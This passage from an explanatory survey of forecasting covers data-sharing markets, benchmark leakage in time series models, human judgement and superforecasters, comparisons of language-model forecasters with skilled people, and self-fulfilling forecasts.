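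Data can also leak once the model is in use. If an owner contributes 6 to a rival's forecast and the rival knows the coefficient is 0.3, the rival can divide 6 by 0.3 to work out that the owner's latest output was 20.

Owners can protect themselves by adding random noise to their data. Differential privacy, a formal privacy standard, limits how much one record can affect what others see. Its strict form lets a change to one record multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. In one simulation with two owners, the noise gave an ε of 20, which allows a factor of about 485 million and so offers hardly any protection. Even so, noise can reduce the benefit of pooling. In a simulation with ten owners, pooling improved the forecasts of seven of them without noise, but of only one when they added noise to their data. Adding the noise to the coefficients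 instead does not stop a rival, who can treat the noisy coefficients as the unknowns and solve the same equations.

Encryption is usually safer. With homomorphic encryption, a server can do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This takes a lot of computation, though, and some versions rely on an outside party that issues the keys and must not collude with the server. Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that the methods then available could hardly guarantee privacy when each owner holds a different variable.

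### Paying for data

Owners who are willing to trust a central platform may still want a reason to take part. Pinson, Han and Kazempour (2021), in *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting*, propose paying them. A buyer posts a forecasting task on the platform and specifies a type of regression model, a loss function and a price for each unit of loss removed. Sellers upload their data to the platform, which does not pass them on to other companies. The platform discards data that do not help, fits the model with and without the remaining data, and charges the buyer

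number of data points × (loss with own data − loss with all data) × price.

The platform divides this payment among the sellers using Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A seller's Shapley value is the average reduction in loss from adding its data, taken over every order in which the sellers could join. Suppose the buyer's loss is 10 without any seller's data, 8 with seller A's, 9 with seller B's and 8 with both. If A joins first, its data reduce the loss by 2 and B's data reduce it no further. If B joins first, each seller's data reduce it by 1. A therefore earns 1.5 times the price and B earns 0.5 times the price.

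Pinson and colleagues prove that the sellers together receive exactly what the buyer pays, that no seller has to pay, and that sellers earn most by supplying their true data. The last result is exact only for the true expected loss, which the platform has to estimate from a sample. Calculating the payments is also slow because it requires fitting a model for every combination of sellers, which means 256 models for eight sellers and more than a million for twenty.

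The researchers tested the market on realistic simulated records from nine wind farms in South Carolina, within 150 km of one another. One farm bought data from the other eight to forecast its output an hour ahead. Across 10,000 hours not used to fit the model, the squared-error loss of its forecasts fell from 3.09% to 2.53%. The farm paid about $10,900 in total for these better forecasts and for a better fit to the earlier data. The researchers set the price themselves, so the test shows that the data were useful but not that real companies would trade them on these terms.

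The value of data also depends on which forecast the buyer wants. In another simulation, one variable affected only the spread of outcomes. Its seller earned nothing from it when the buyer forecast the median, but €333 for the 10% quantile and €342 for the 90% quantile.

The payment rule has a serious weakness, which is that sellers can profit by copying their data. Suppose A also sells an exact copy under another name. B now earns something only by joining before both versions of A's data, which happens in a third of the possible orders. A's total rises to 1.67 and B's falls to 0.33, although the buyer has gained no new information. Further copies make the division still more unequal:

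| Versions of A's data | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.09 |

B can restore the original division by making as many copies as A, but the platform then has to fit far more models.

Pinson and colleagues point to a defence by Agarwal and others, which reduces the payment for data that resemble another seller's. Suppose an exact duplicate halves the payment for each version and the platform ignores any other resemblance. Selling a copy then reduces A's total from 1.5 to 0.83, so A no longer gains by it. But the sellers together receive only 1.17 of the 2 units the buyer owes. If the platform also reduced payments for partial resemblance, it would penalise honest sellers whose data happen to be similar, such as neighbouring wind farms. Another defence is to treat everything a company sells as one dataset, but this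 works only if the platform can tell who is behind each account.

### Paying for forecasts

Companies that will not part with their data may still be willing to sell forecasts made from them. Raja and colleagues designed a market for this in *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022). Sellers submit forecasts and place a wager on them, and the platform combines the forecasts for the buyer. The design builds on an earlier mechanism by Lambert and others, in which each seller receives

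wager × (1 + own score − average score),

where scores run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and larger wagers count for more in the average. If two sellers each wager 10 and score 0.8 and 0.6, they get back 11 and 9. A seller who splits a wager of 10 between two accounts with the same forecast gets back 5.50 on each, so this mechanism gives no reward for copying.

Raja and colleagues add a payment from the buyer that depends on how much the sellers improve the buyer's own forecast. Their market does not use past performance, so newcomers can compete at once, but a good record gives a seller no extra weight. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) addresses the problem that sellers may not submit a forecast every time. It also distinguishes markets that reward only the best forecast from those that reward every participant. Rewarding every participant suits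 forecast combination better, because even a less accurate forecast can improve an average.

Nobody has established in general whether wagers make good weights for combining forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proposes testing whether weighting by wager does better than equal weighting when sellers wager strategically. It should do better if better-informed sellers wager more. But rational sellers may not want to wager, because anyone willing to bet against them may know something they don't. A subsidy, such as the buyer's payment, can overcome this reluctance.

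In Petropoulos and colleagues, Pinson suggests that payments could also help with forecast reconciliation, which means adjusting forecasts so that they add up. Suppose a bakery's three shops forecast sales of 50, 60 and 70 loaves, a total of 180, while head office forecasts 200. One simple method spreads the difference equally over the four forecasts, which raises the shops' forecasts to 55, 65 and 75 and lowers head office's to 195. If the first shop then sells 50 loaves, reconciliation has made its forecast worse, and Pinson suggests compensating the shop for the lost accuracy.

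Companies that trade on their forecasts can lose money because of this problem. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) reports that reconciling wind power forecasts for accuracy alone can cost individual producers revenue, particularly when errors are more expensive for some than for others. The paper proposes choosing the adjustments by their effect on revenue instead. Compensation could also work, but a shop that is paid for lost accuracy gains when the reconciled forecast is bad, so the payment rule would have to keep it from distorting its original forecast.

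### Data that change after publication

Data that anyone can download may differ from what forecasters had at the time. Statistical agencies publish their first estimate of economic output within weeks and revise it as more information arrives. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first reported that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it revised the figure to 6.2%, and by 2011 to 8.9%. If a test used today's figures, a model forecasting early 2009 would have information about the size of the fall that nobody had then. Revisions also change how accurate a forecast appears, since a forecast of a 4% fall would be close to the first estimate but far from the later ones.

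Clements and Hendry's taxonomy includes this problem as a mismeasured latest value. In the earlier example, with a persistence of 0.8 and random shocks with a variance of 9, the correct model has an expected squared error of 9 if it starts from the final figure. Suppose the first figure differs from the final one by an unbiased error with a variance of 4. The expected squared error in real time is then

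9 + 0.8² × 4 = 11.56,

so a test on final figures understates it by 22%. For the naive forecast, the error rises from 10 to 14. Final figures therefore flatter both methods here, and the naive forecast more than the model.

How forecasters should respond depends on why the figures are revised. If the first figure is the true value plus measurement noise, they should give it less weight. In the example, giving the latest deviation a weight of 0.69 instead of 0.8 lowers the error from 11.56 to 11.2. If the agency had already made the best use of what it knew, and revisions reflect only new information, lowering the weight does not help.

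In 1991, Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the American index of leading indicators, which combines series that tend to turn before the economy does. Earlier tests had used revised data. Diebold and Rudebusch reconstructed the figures available at each date and found that the index forecast output substantially worse with these than with the revised data. The revised index had done better partly because its compilers had changed its components and weights over the years, after seeing which series had given good warnings. Economists now keep real-time data sets, which preserve the figures as they stood on each date, for tests of this kind.

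### Benchmarks that models have already seen

Time series foundation models can also bring later information into a test, because their training data come from the same public archives as the benchmarks. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the training data include the test series, from indirect leakage, where they include related series from the same period.

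Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the published descriptions of 22 models. Only 6% of the datasets had not been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Some models were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was also used, as supposedly unseen data, to test others. Such overlaps are hard to find because archives rename and rescale their data, and one well-known electricity dataset has at least three names.

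The best evidence on direct leakage comes from the GIFT-Eval team, which compared an existing version of the Moirai model, whose training data included a small part of the benchmark, with a version the team trained without it. According to Meyer and colleagues, leakage lowered the average percentage error by 34 points for the largest model and 4 points for the smallest. These averages may be unreliable, because the results that Meyer and colleagues reproduce contain the same six pairs of figures for two different datasets, which looks like a copying error. The two versions' training data also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

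To study indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues trained a small model to forecast the S&P 500, an American share index, during the crash of early 2020. The training data excluded the S&P 500 but included seven other share indices, which ended in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020 in the other. Up to the start of May, the average error was about 12% lower when the training data covered the crash. The advantage appeared in eight of ten runs, which differed in their random starting values, and disappeared after May. The spread of the runs implies a 95% interval of very roughly 3% to 21%, but this doesn't show how much the effect would vary between crashes, because all the runs concern the same one. The effect can be much larger when most of the training series are closely related to the target. In Rodrigo and Ortiz's experiment with public transport in Madrid, a model forecast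 metro journeys with 43% less error when its training data included bus, train and road traffic from the test period.

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) looked for direct leakage in a released model. They used daily rainfall from American gauges, some of which were in the training data of Amazon's original Chronos models. They matched the data value by value to confirm that 299 stretches of 576 days from 2010 to 2014 were in the training files. They compared these with 300 stretches from other gauges in the same network and years, typically about 39 km from the nearest gauge in the training data. Each model received 512 days of data and forecast the next 64.

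Chronos's forecasts were slightly worse for the gauges in its training files than for other gauges at all four model sizes, although any benefit from having seen the data should have made them better. Rainfall at the training gauges was harder to predict, and five models that had apparently never seen any of the gauges also forecast it less accurately. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues put an upper limit of about 5% on the advantage from having seen a gauge's record, measured by a version of the logarithmic score. The limit rises to between 5.2% and 5.7% if neighbouring gauges, which record the same storms, are not treated as independent.

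The 5% limit is weaker evidence than it appears. The study had a good chance of detecting only an advantage of at least 11.5%, and the limit is lower than that because the observed difference happened to go the other way. The study also tested only one family of models on one kind of data. Its result doesn't contradict the 12% found for share indices, because the comparison misses most indirect leakage. Chronos had trained on nearby gauges and on other records of the same weather, which would have helped it with both groups.

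A second experiment suggests why the advantage was small. Yang and colleagues inserted copies of rainfall records into new training data and continued to train six models on them. A small Chronos model began to forecast a copied record noticeably better after about 20 exposures to it. They estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of the rainfall records about once, and had only a 1 in 551 chance of including any particular 576-day stretch in full. The result for Chronos can't be assumed to hold for other models, because the number of exposures needed varied widely. Two earlier versions of TimesFM showed an effect after about 10 exposures to exact copies and after 20 to blends of a record with other series, while a small Moirai model showed none after 320.

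The usual error measures would not have shown any effect on this data. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was nearly always zero, whichever model produced it. The smallest Chronos model and the larger ones had identical scaled absolute errors on more than 97% of the stretches.

Kong and colleagues recommend ranking zero-shot models in separate groups because the models use different information. If a model looks up other series, its database and the database's date would have to be published, since the database can contain the test period even if the training data do not.

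Meyer and colleagues go further and propose testing models only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This treats all the models equally, but it cannot measure how much leakage had inflated their earlier scores, because the new period may be easier or harder to forecast. In the rainfall study, data from June 2024 onwards were easier for Chronos to forecast than data from the same network of gauges in 2010 to 2014. This difference was about twice as large as the difference between gauges inside and outside the training data.

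## Judgement by people and by language models

A model cannot use information that is missing from its data. If the council closes the street outside the bakery next Saturday, the baker can expect fewer customers, but a model fitted to past sales will forecast an ordinary Saturday. Similarly, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that someone whose formula accurately predicts a man's visits to the cinema should ignore it on learning that the man has just broken his leg.

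In practice, people too often see a case as an exception that justifies overriding a formula. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Roughly half of the studies found little difference, and the experts did clearly better in at most 16%.

An adjustment improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the change needed. Suppose the model forecasts 50 loaves and the baker cuts this to 30 because of the closure. The cut improves the forecast only if sales turn out below 40. Making half the cut is safer because a forecast of 40 is more accurate than the model's whenever sales are below 45.

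A forecaster with a record of past adjustments can calculate what fraction of the next one to keep. The fraction that would have minimised squared error is

average of (adjustment × change needed) ÷ average of (adjustment²).

If the baker once added 10 loaves when 2 were needed, and another time added 20 when 14 were needed, the fraction is 300/500, or 0.6. Forecasters can therefore use theory to decide how far to trust judgement about events that recur, such as promotions, but it helps much less with the first street closure.

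### What managers' adjustments achieve

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies that routinely adjusted the output of their forecasting software. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

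*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier account of the research, describes the four companies as a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. They adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average, and the food company adjusted 91%. Excluding the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that managers risk a large change only when they have good information, whereas many small changes just show that someone has looked at the forecast. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts presented early, before they tire.

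More than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism about promotions and price cuts. They calculate that allowing only downward adjustments would have reduced the average percentage error by more than 20 points. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because percentage errors favour low forecasts. If demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, lowering a forecast from 100 to 80 for no reason reduces the expected percentage error from 67% to 53%. This bias does not affect the count of adjustments in the wrong direction, so the optimism is probably real.

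Upward adjustments raised the retailer's average percentage error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the highest demand, much as the baker bakes enough to meet the 75% quantile. They called this estimate a forecast without defining it, so other managers could easily have mistaken it for expected sales.

Averages over all adjustments can also hide the useful ones. At the manufacturer Newell Rubbermaid, managers' reviews made the statistical forecasts less accurate overall, but some of the changes may still have been worth making. There is also no general rule about how large an adjustment should be. Makridakis and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which adjustments reduced errors only when they were not too large.

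People do worse when they have no extra information to contribute. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, a 2024 review, describes experiments in which students forecast artificial series whose level sometimes changed. The students detected the changes later than exponential smoothing did, and also extrapolated from random noise. People did better in a 2018 study that Makridakis and colleagues describe, where they had the more limited task of judging whether a series had a trend or a seasonal pattern, and this determined the model. Their choices were as good as an algorithm's on average and more often avoided the worst model. Pooling the choices of five people gave significantly better forecasts than the algorithm.

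### Algorithm aversion

Managers may also override a model because they have seen it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this in 2015 with tasks such as using application data to predict how well business students would do. Participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

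This reaction is harmful because even the best possible forecast has errors. It is sensible to compare the model's average error with the alternative's, but a single large error is easier to remember.

People are less averse to using a model's forecasts when they can adjust them slightly. In a follow-up published in 2018, participants predicted school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. About half chose to rely on the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Around 70% chose it when they could alter each forecast, and the share was similar whether the limit was ten percentile points or two. A two-point limit can add at most two points to any error, so it gets more people to use a better forecast with little loss of accuracy.

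People are not always averse to algorithms. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Those participants had generally not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference from studies that found aversion.

### Skilled forecasters

Most of the evidence that some people forecast world events better than others comes from the Good Judgment Project. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues entered it in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about elections, conflicts and economies with probabilities, which they updated as news arrived.

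The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to measure what improved their forecasts. Less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. The training included advice to start from how often similar events had happened before. In the first year, teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone, according to *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner.

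The project named the top 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. About 70% of them stayed in the top group from one year to the next, far more than luck could explain. Their accuracy also improved by about half after they joined these teams, but the project had not chosen them at random, so the teams may not explain all of the improvement.

The organisers combined the volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. They then moved the result away from 50%, a step called extremising. Tetlock and Gardner report that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

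Extremising has a sound basis in probability theory. Suppose two people start from even odds and each concludes that an event has a 70% chance, or odds of 7 to 3. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. If they both relied on the same article, the combined probability is still 70%. The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which the organiser usually has to estimate from past results. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) develops this idea into a general method that removes any bias from the forecasts, then combines them according to how their information differs.

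### Bias, information and noise

In 2021, Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers proposed a model of why some people forecast better than others. In the model, an event happens if a hidden, normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold. Each forecaster perceives a signal about this quantity. Bias shifts the signal up or down, information is the part of the signal that varies with the hidden quantity, and noise is variation unrelated to it. Forecasters turn the signal into a probability as if it contained no bias or noise.

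Noise can remove most of the benefit of being informed. For an event with a 50% probability, a forecaster with no information has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster whose signal captures half the variance of the hidden quantity, without bias or noise, scores 0.167. If the signal also contains noise with the same variance as the information, the score rises to 0.232. Averaging the signals of four such forecasters, with the same information but independent noise, lowers the score to 0.188, but it would not reduce a bias they shared.

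Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to the Good Judgment Project's data. They estimated that lower noise accounted for roughly half of the gains from training, teamwork and selecting talented people, and that less bias and more information accounted for the rest. The contribution from lower noise was surprising because the training was designed largely to reduce bias.

The model leads to advice that forecasters can test. If noise is the main problem, an organisation should average more opinions or standardise how people reach them before paying for more research. But the model does more to divide forecast error into parts than to explain how people reason. Anything in a forecast that varies without relation to outcomes counts as noise, so the model can't distinguish a person who consistently relies on a useless clue from one who answers at random. The division also depends on the assumption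 of normal distributions.

### How a language model makes a forecast

Most forecasting systems built on language models follow similar steps:

1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for news and data, and discards what is irrelevant or out of date.
2. A language model reads the results and reasons towards a probability.
3. The system repeats this several times, often with different models, because the answers vary.
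4. It combines the answers, for example by taking their median.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs simple systems of this kind, known as bots. Their prompt makes the model consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. It also advises giving extra weight to the status quo. Each bot answers five times and submits a combination of the answers.

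Commercial systems do more research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody can score these answers yet, and forecasts that agree could share the same mistake.

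Averaging repeated judgements reduces noise for the same reason that averaging statistical forecasts does, but the harm from adding weak forecasters can outweigh the benefit. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, teams of up to ten leading bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

Developers can also train a model on questions whose answers are known, using a proper score as the reward. The answers are unbiased but very noisy, since an event with a 60% chance is recorded as either 0 or 1. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares training on these outcomes with training on prediction-market prices, which vary less but may be biased. Suppose the true chance is 60% and the market price is consistently 70%. The price has a squared error of 0.01. The average outcome of n comparable questions has an expected squared error of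 0.24/n, so it becomes more accurate than the price after 24 questions, or sooner if the market's bias is larger.

The score used in training affects what a language model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of one language model with different proper scores and used the bias, information and noise model to compare them with the untrained version. Training with the Brier score produced the largest gain from information and little gain from lower noise, while the logarithmic score produced a comparatively large gain from lower noise. Two other scores made the forecasts noisier, which offset some of their gains.

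### How language models compare with skilled people

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that compares language models with superforecasters on questions about the future. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the other half are template questions about data series such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model then tested, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

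In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but do not establish it.

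The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the comparison relies on adjusting for the difficulty of questions that only one side answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Good Judgment Project's results on teams support its point. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

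Another complication is that the market questions came with a market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. This standard is demanding because the benchmark uses the price on the day forecasts are due, while the forecasters saw one from ten days earlier. Even against the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying it would have.

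On the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, copying the market price scored 70.9. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than copying it. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have improved on the price. Both also beat the market in tests without the correction, and leaving it out is reasonable here because others had singled out these two forecasters in advance. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 market questions.

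Metaculus makes a fresher comparison. Its tournaments put a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots, which it selects on separate questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability of the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability of it).

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question. For each lead, the last column of the table shows the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 60%.

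| Tournament | Professionals' lead | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 59.8% |

The leads in the third quarter of 2024 and the first half of 2025 were statistically significant, but neither lead in 2026 was (the summer p-value was 0.935). About a hundred shared questions, as in the spring, are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. The 95% interval for the spring ran from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4 points.

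When Wilson ranked everyone together, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The bots' result also depends on selecting good bots, since a team of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why he no longer thinks that language models lag far behind people. De Neufville is a human forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. He had considered hard-to-define judgement essential, but now suspects that people often use it as a substitute for research they have no time to do. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He still finds that such systems can be overconfident, misapply probability and miss connections.

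### Why back-tests mislead

Questions about the future can take months to resolve, so developers often back-test their systems by asking about past events as if the answers were still unknown. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how easily the answers leak into these tests.

The choice of questions can cause leakage. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a back-test in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was no. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another could be inferred in similar ways. Developers can avoid this by using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer.

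Questions written from news reports after the event are also suspect, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a bin on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked in advance. Even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the answers right by using shortcuts in such data.

Search engines can reveal later knowledge through their ranking, even when every page is correctly dated. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. A model's training data may also cover events after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, but gave the correct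 date when the prompt changed the cutoff to November. The date could have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a meeting.

To keep information from after the forecast date out of a forecast, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the model's explanation into separate claims, checks the date of each one and builds the forecast only from claims that pass. Telling a model to ignore later information does not solve the problem, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

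Besides leakage, a benchmark can mislead when its questions all depend on the same event. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and every question has a 90% chance of "yes" if one party wins and 10% if the other does. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who answers 90% scores 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses. The gambler's expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. A proper score rewards honesty on average, but not when only first place counts. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

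They do not claim that these flaws explain the good results in the literature. The ForecastBench and Metaculus tournaments avoid most of the leakage because nobody knew the answers when the systems made their forecasts.

### Consistency without a theory of reasoning

Developers can test some aspects of a forecast before the outcome is known. If a system gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%, at least one probability must be wrong. In 2024, Paleka and another group of colleagues developed such checks using negations, combinations of events and conditional probabilities. They measured each inconsistency by the risk-free profit a trader could make from it. In the example above, a trader could sell two bets, one on each outcome, for a total of €1.10 and pay out only €1. Systems with fewer inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores once the answers were known.

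The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any inconsistent set of probabilities there is a consistent set with a lower, and therefore better, total Brier score, whatever happens. For example, changing the probabilities of an event and its opposite from 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% lowers the total from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event occurs, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it does not. The improvement is small because making probabilities consistent adds no information about the event. A system that gives the event 5% and its opposite 95% is consistent even if the event is almost certain.

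Probability theory also gives a rule for updating a belief once someone has decided how strongly the evidence supports each outcome. The rule doesn't determine how much a Vatican newsletter should change the chance of a papal visit. A forecasting system has to make hundreds of judgements like this, and developers have learned mostly by trial and error what helps. In Metaculus's spring tournament, allowing a model more reasoning improved its score in all eight comparisons where nothing else differed. GPT-5.1's average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points. Switching between search providers made no clear difference. Metaculus also published the winning bot's design, but declined to attribute the win to any part of it.

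## Forecasts that change the outcome

A central bank influences the events it forecasts, unlike Metaculus's bots. Makridakis and colleagues describe a bank that forecasts next year's house prices and then raises interest rates in response, so prices end up below the forecast. Suppose it forecast a rise of 8% and prices rose by 3%. The forecast looks five percentage points too high, although prices might have risen by 8% if the bank had left interest rates alone.

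A forecast is performative if publishing or using it changes the probability of what it forecasts. It is self-fulfilling if it raises that probability and self-negating if it lowers it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out, in a discussion of prediction markets, that a self-fulfilling forecast changes how people behave in a way that makes its outcome more likely, but not necessarily certain.

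The bank's forecast is self-negating only if the bank raised rates because of it. If high inflation would have led to the same increase anyway, the error came from an unforeseen change in conditions, not from the forecast itself. The two cases are hard to tell apart because forecasts, polls and news tend to move together. *Price as Focal Point* recommends looking for natural experiments, in which something changes the forecast but not the facts behind it.

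*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that on the night of the 2018 American congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives because its live forecast misread partial counts. Betting odds on a Republican win then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders could see the same partial counts, though, so the forecast may not have caused the whole movement.

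### Whether a published forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) with a proof that a published price forecast can still come true. Herbert Simon replied the same year with a proof for election forecasts.

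Suppose an event has probability f(p) once a forecaster has published the probability p. The graph of f fits in a square, with p from 0 to 1 along the bottom and f(p) from 0 to 1 up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where f(p) = p. The curve starts on the left edge, so on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, so on or below it. If the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A forecast at that point is self-consistent, meaning that the event has the published probability.

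For example, suppose an outbreak has a 90% chance of happening if officials say there is no risk, but only a 30% chance if they say it is certain, because people take precautions. If the actual probability falls linearly with the announced probability p, it is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. The forecast is self-consistent when f(p) = p, which gives p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625.

The proof assumes that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, but some responses jump. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In the paper's simplified version, distancing always prevents the cases, which otherwise always occur. A forecast above 50% is therefore followed by few cases, and a forecast of 50%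 or less by many, so no forecast is right. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the view that continuous responses are rare in society. They seem more plausible when thousands of people react at different thresholds than when one government decides.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

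Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has to know how people will respond in order to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this includes knowing how far they will believe the forecast. If the officials' warnings had only half the expected effect, the response would be 0.9 − 0.3p and the self-consistent forecast would be 0.69 instead of 0.56. In Palacio-Vera's own model, however, a correct public forecast is possible without this knowledge in situations such as traffic, where many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, if they also learn from their errors.

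There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their assumptions about how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the newspaper can't choose between those two on accuracy, even though the bank would probably survive if it published 10% and fail if it published 90%.

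### Why honesty no longer earns the best score

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty treats the event's probability as fixed. If the forecast changes that probability, the expected penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the probability it produces. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the event has a 50% chance. Ordinary forecasters can reduce only the first term, but those with influence can also reduce the second by making the event more predictable.

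In the outbreak example, the penalty is 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p², which is lowest at p = 2.4/4.4, or about 0.545. The officials score best by announcing 54.5%, although the chance of an outbreak is then 57.3%.

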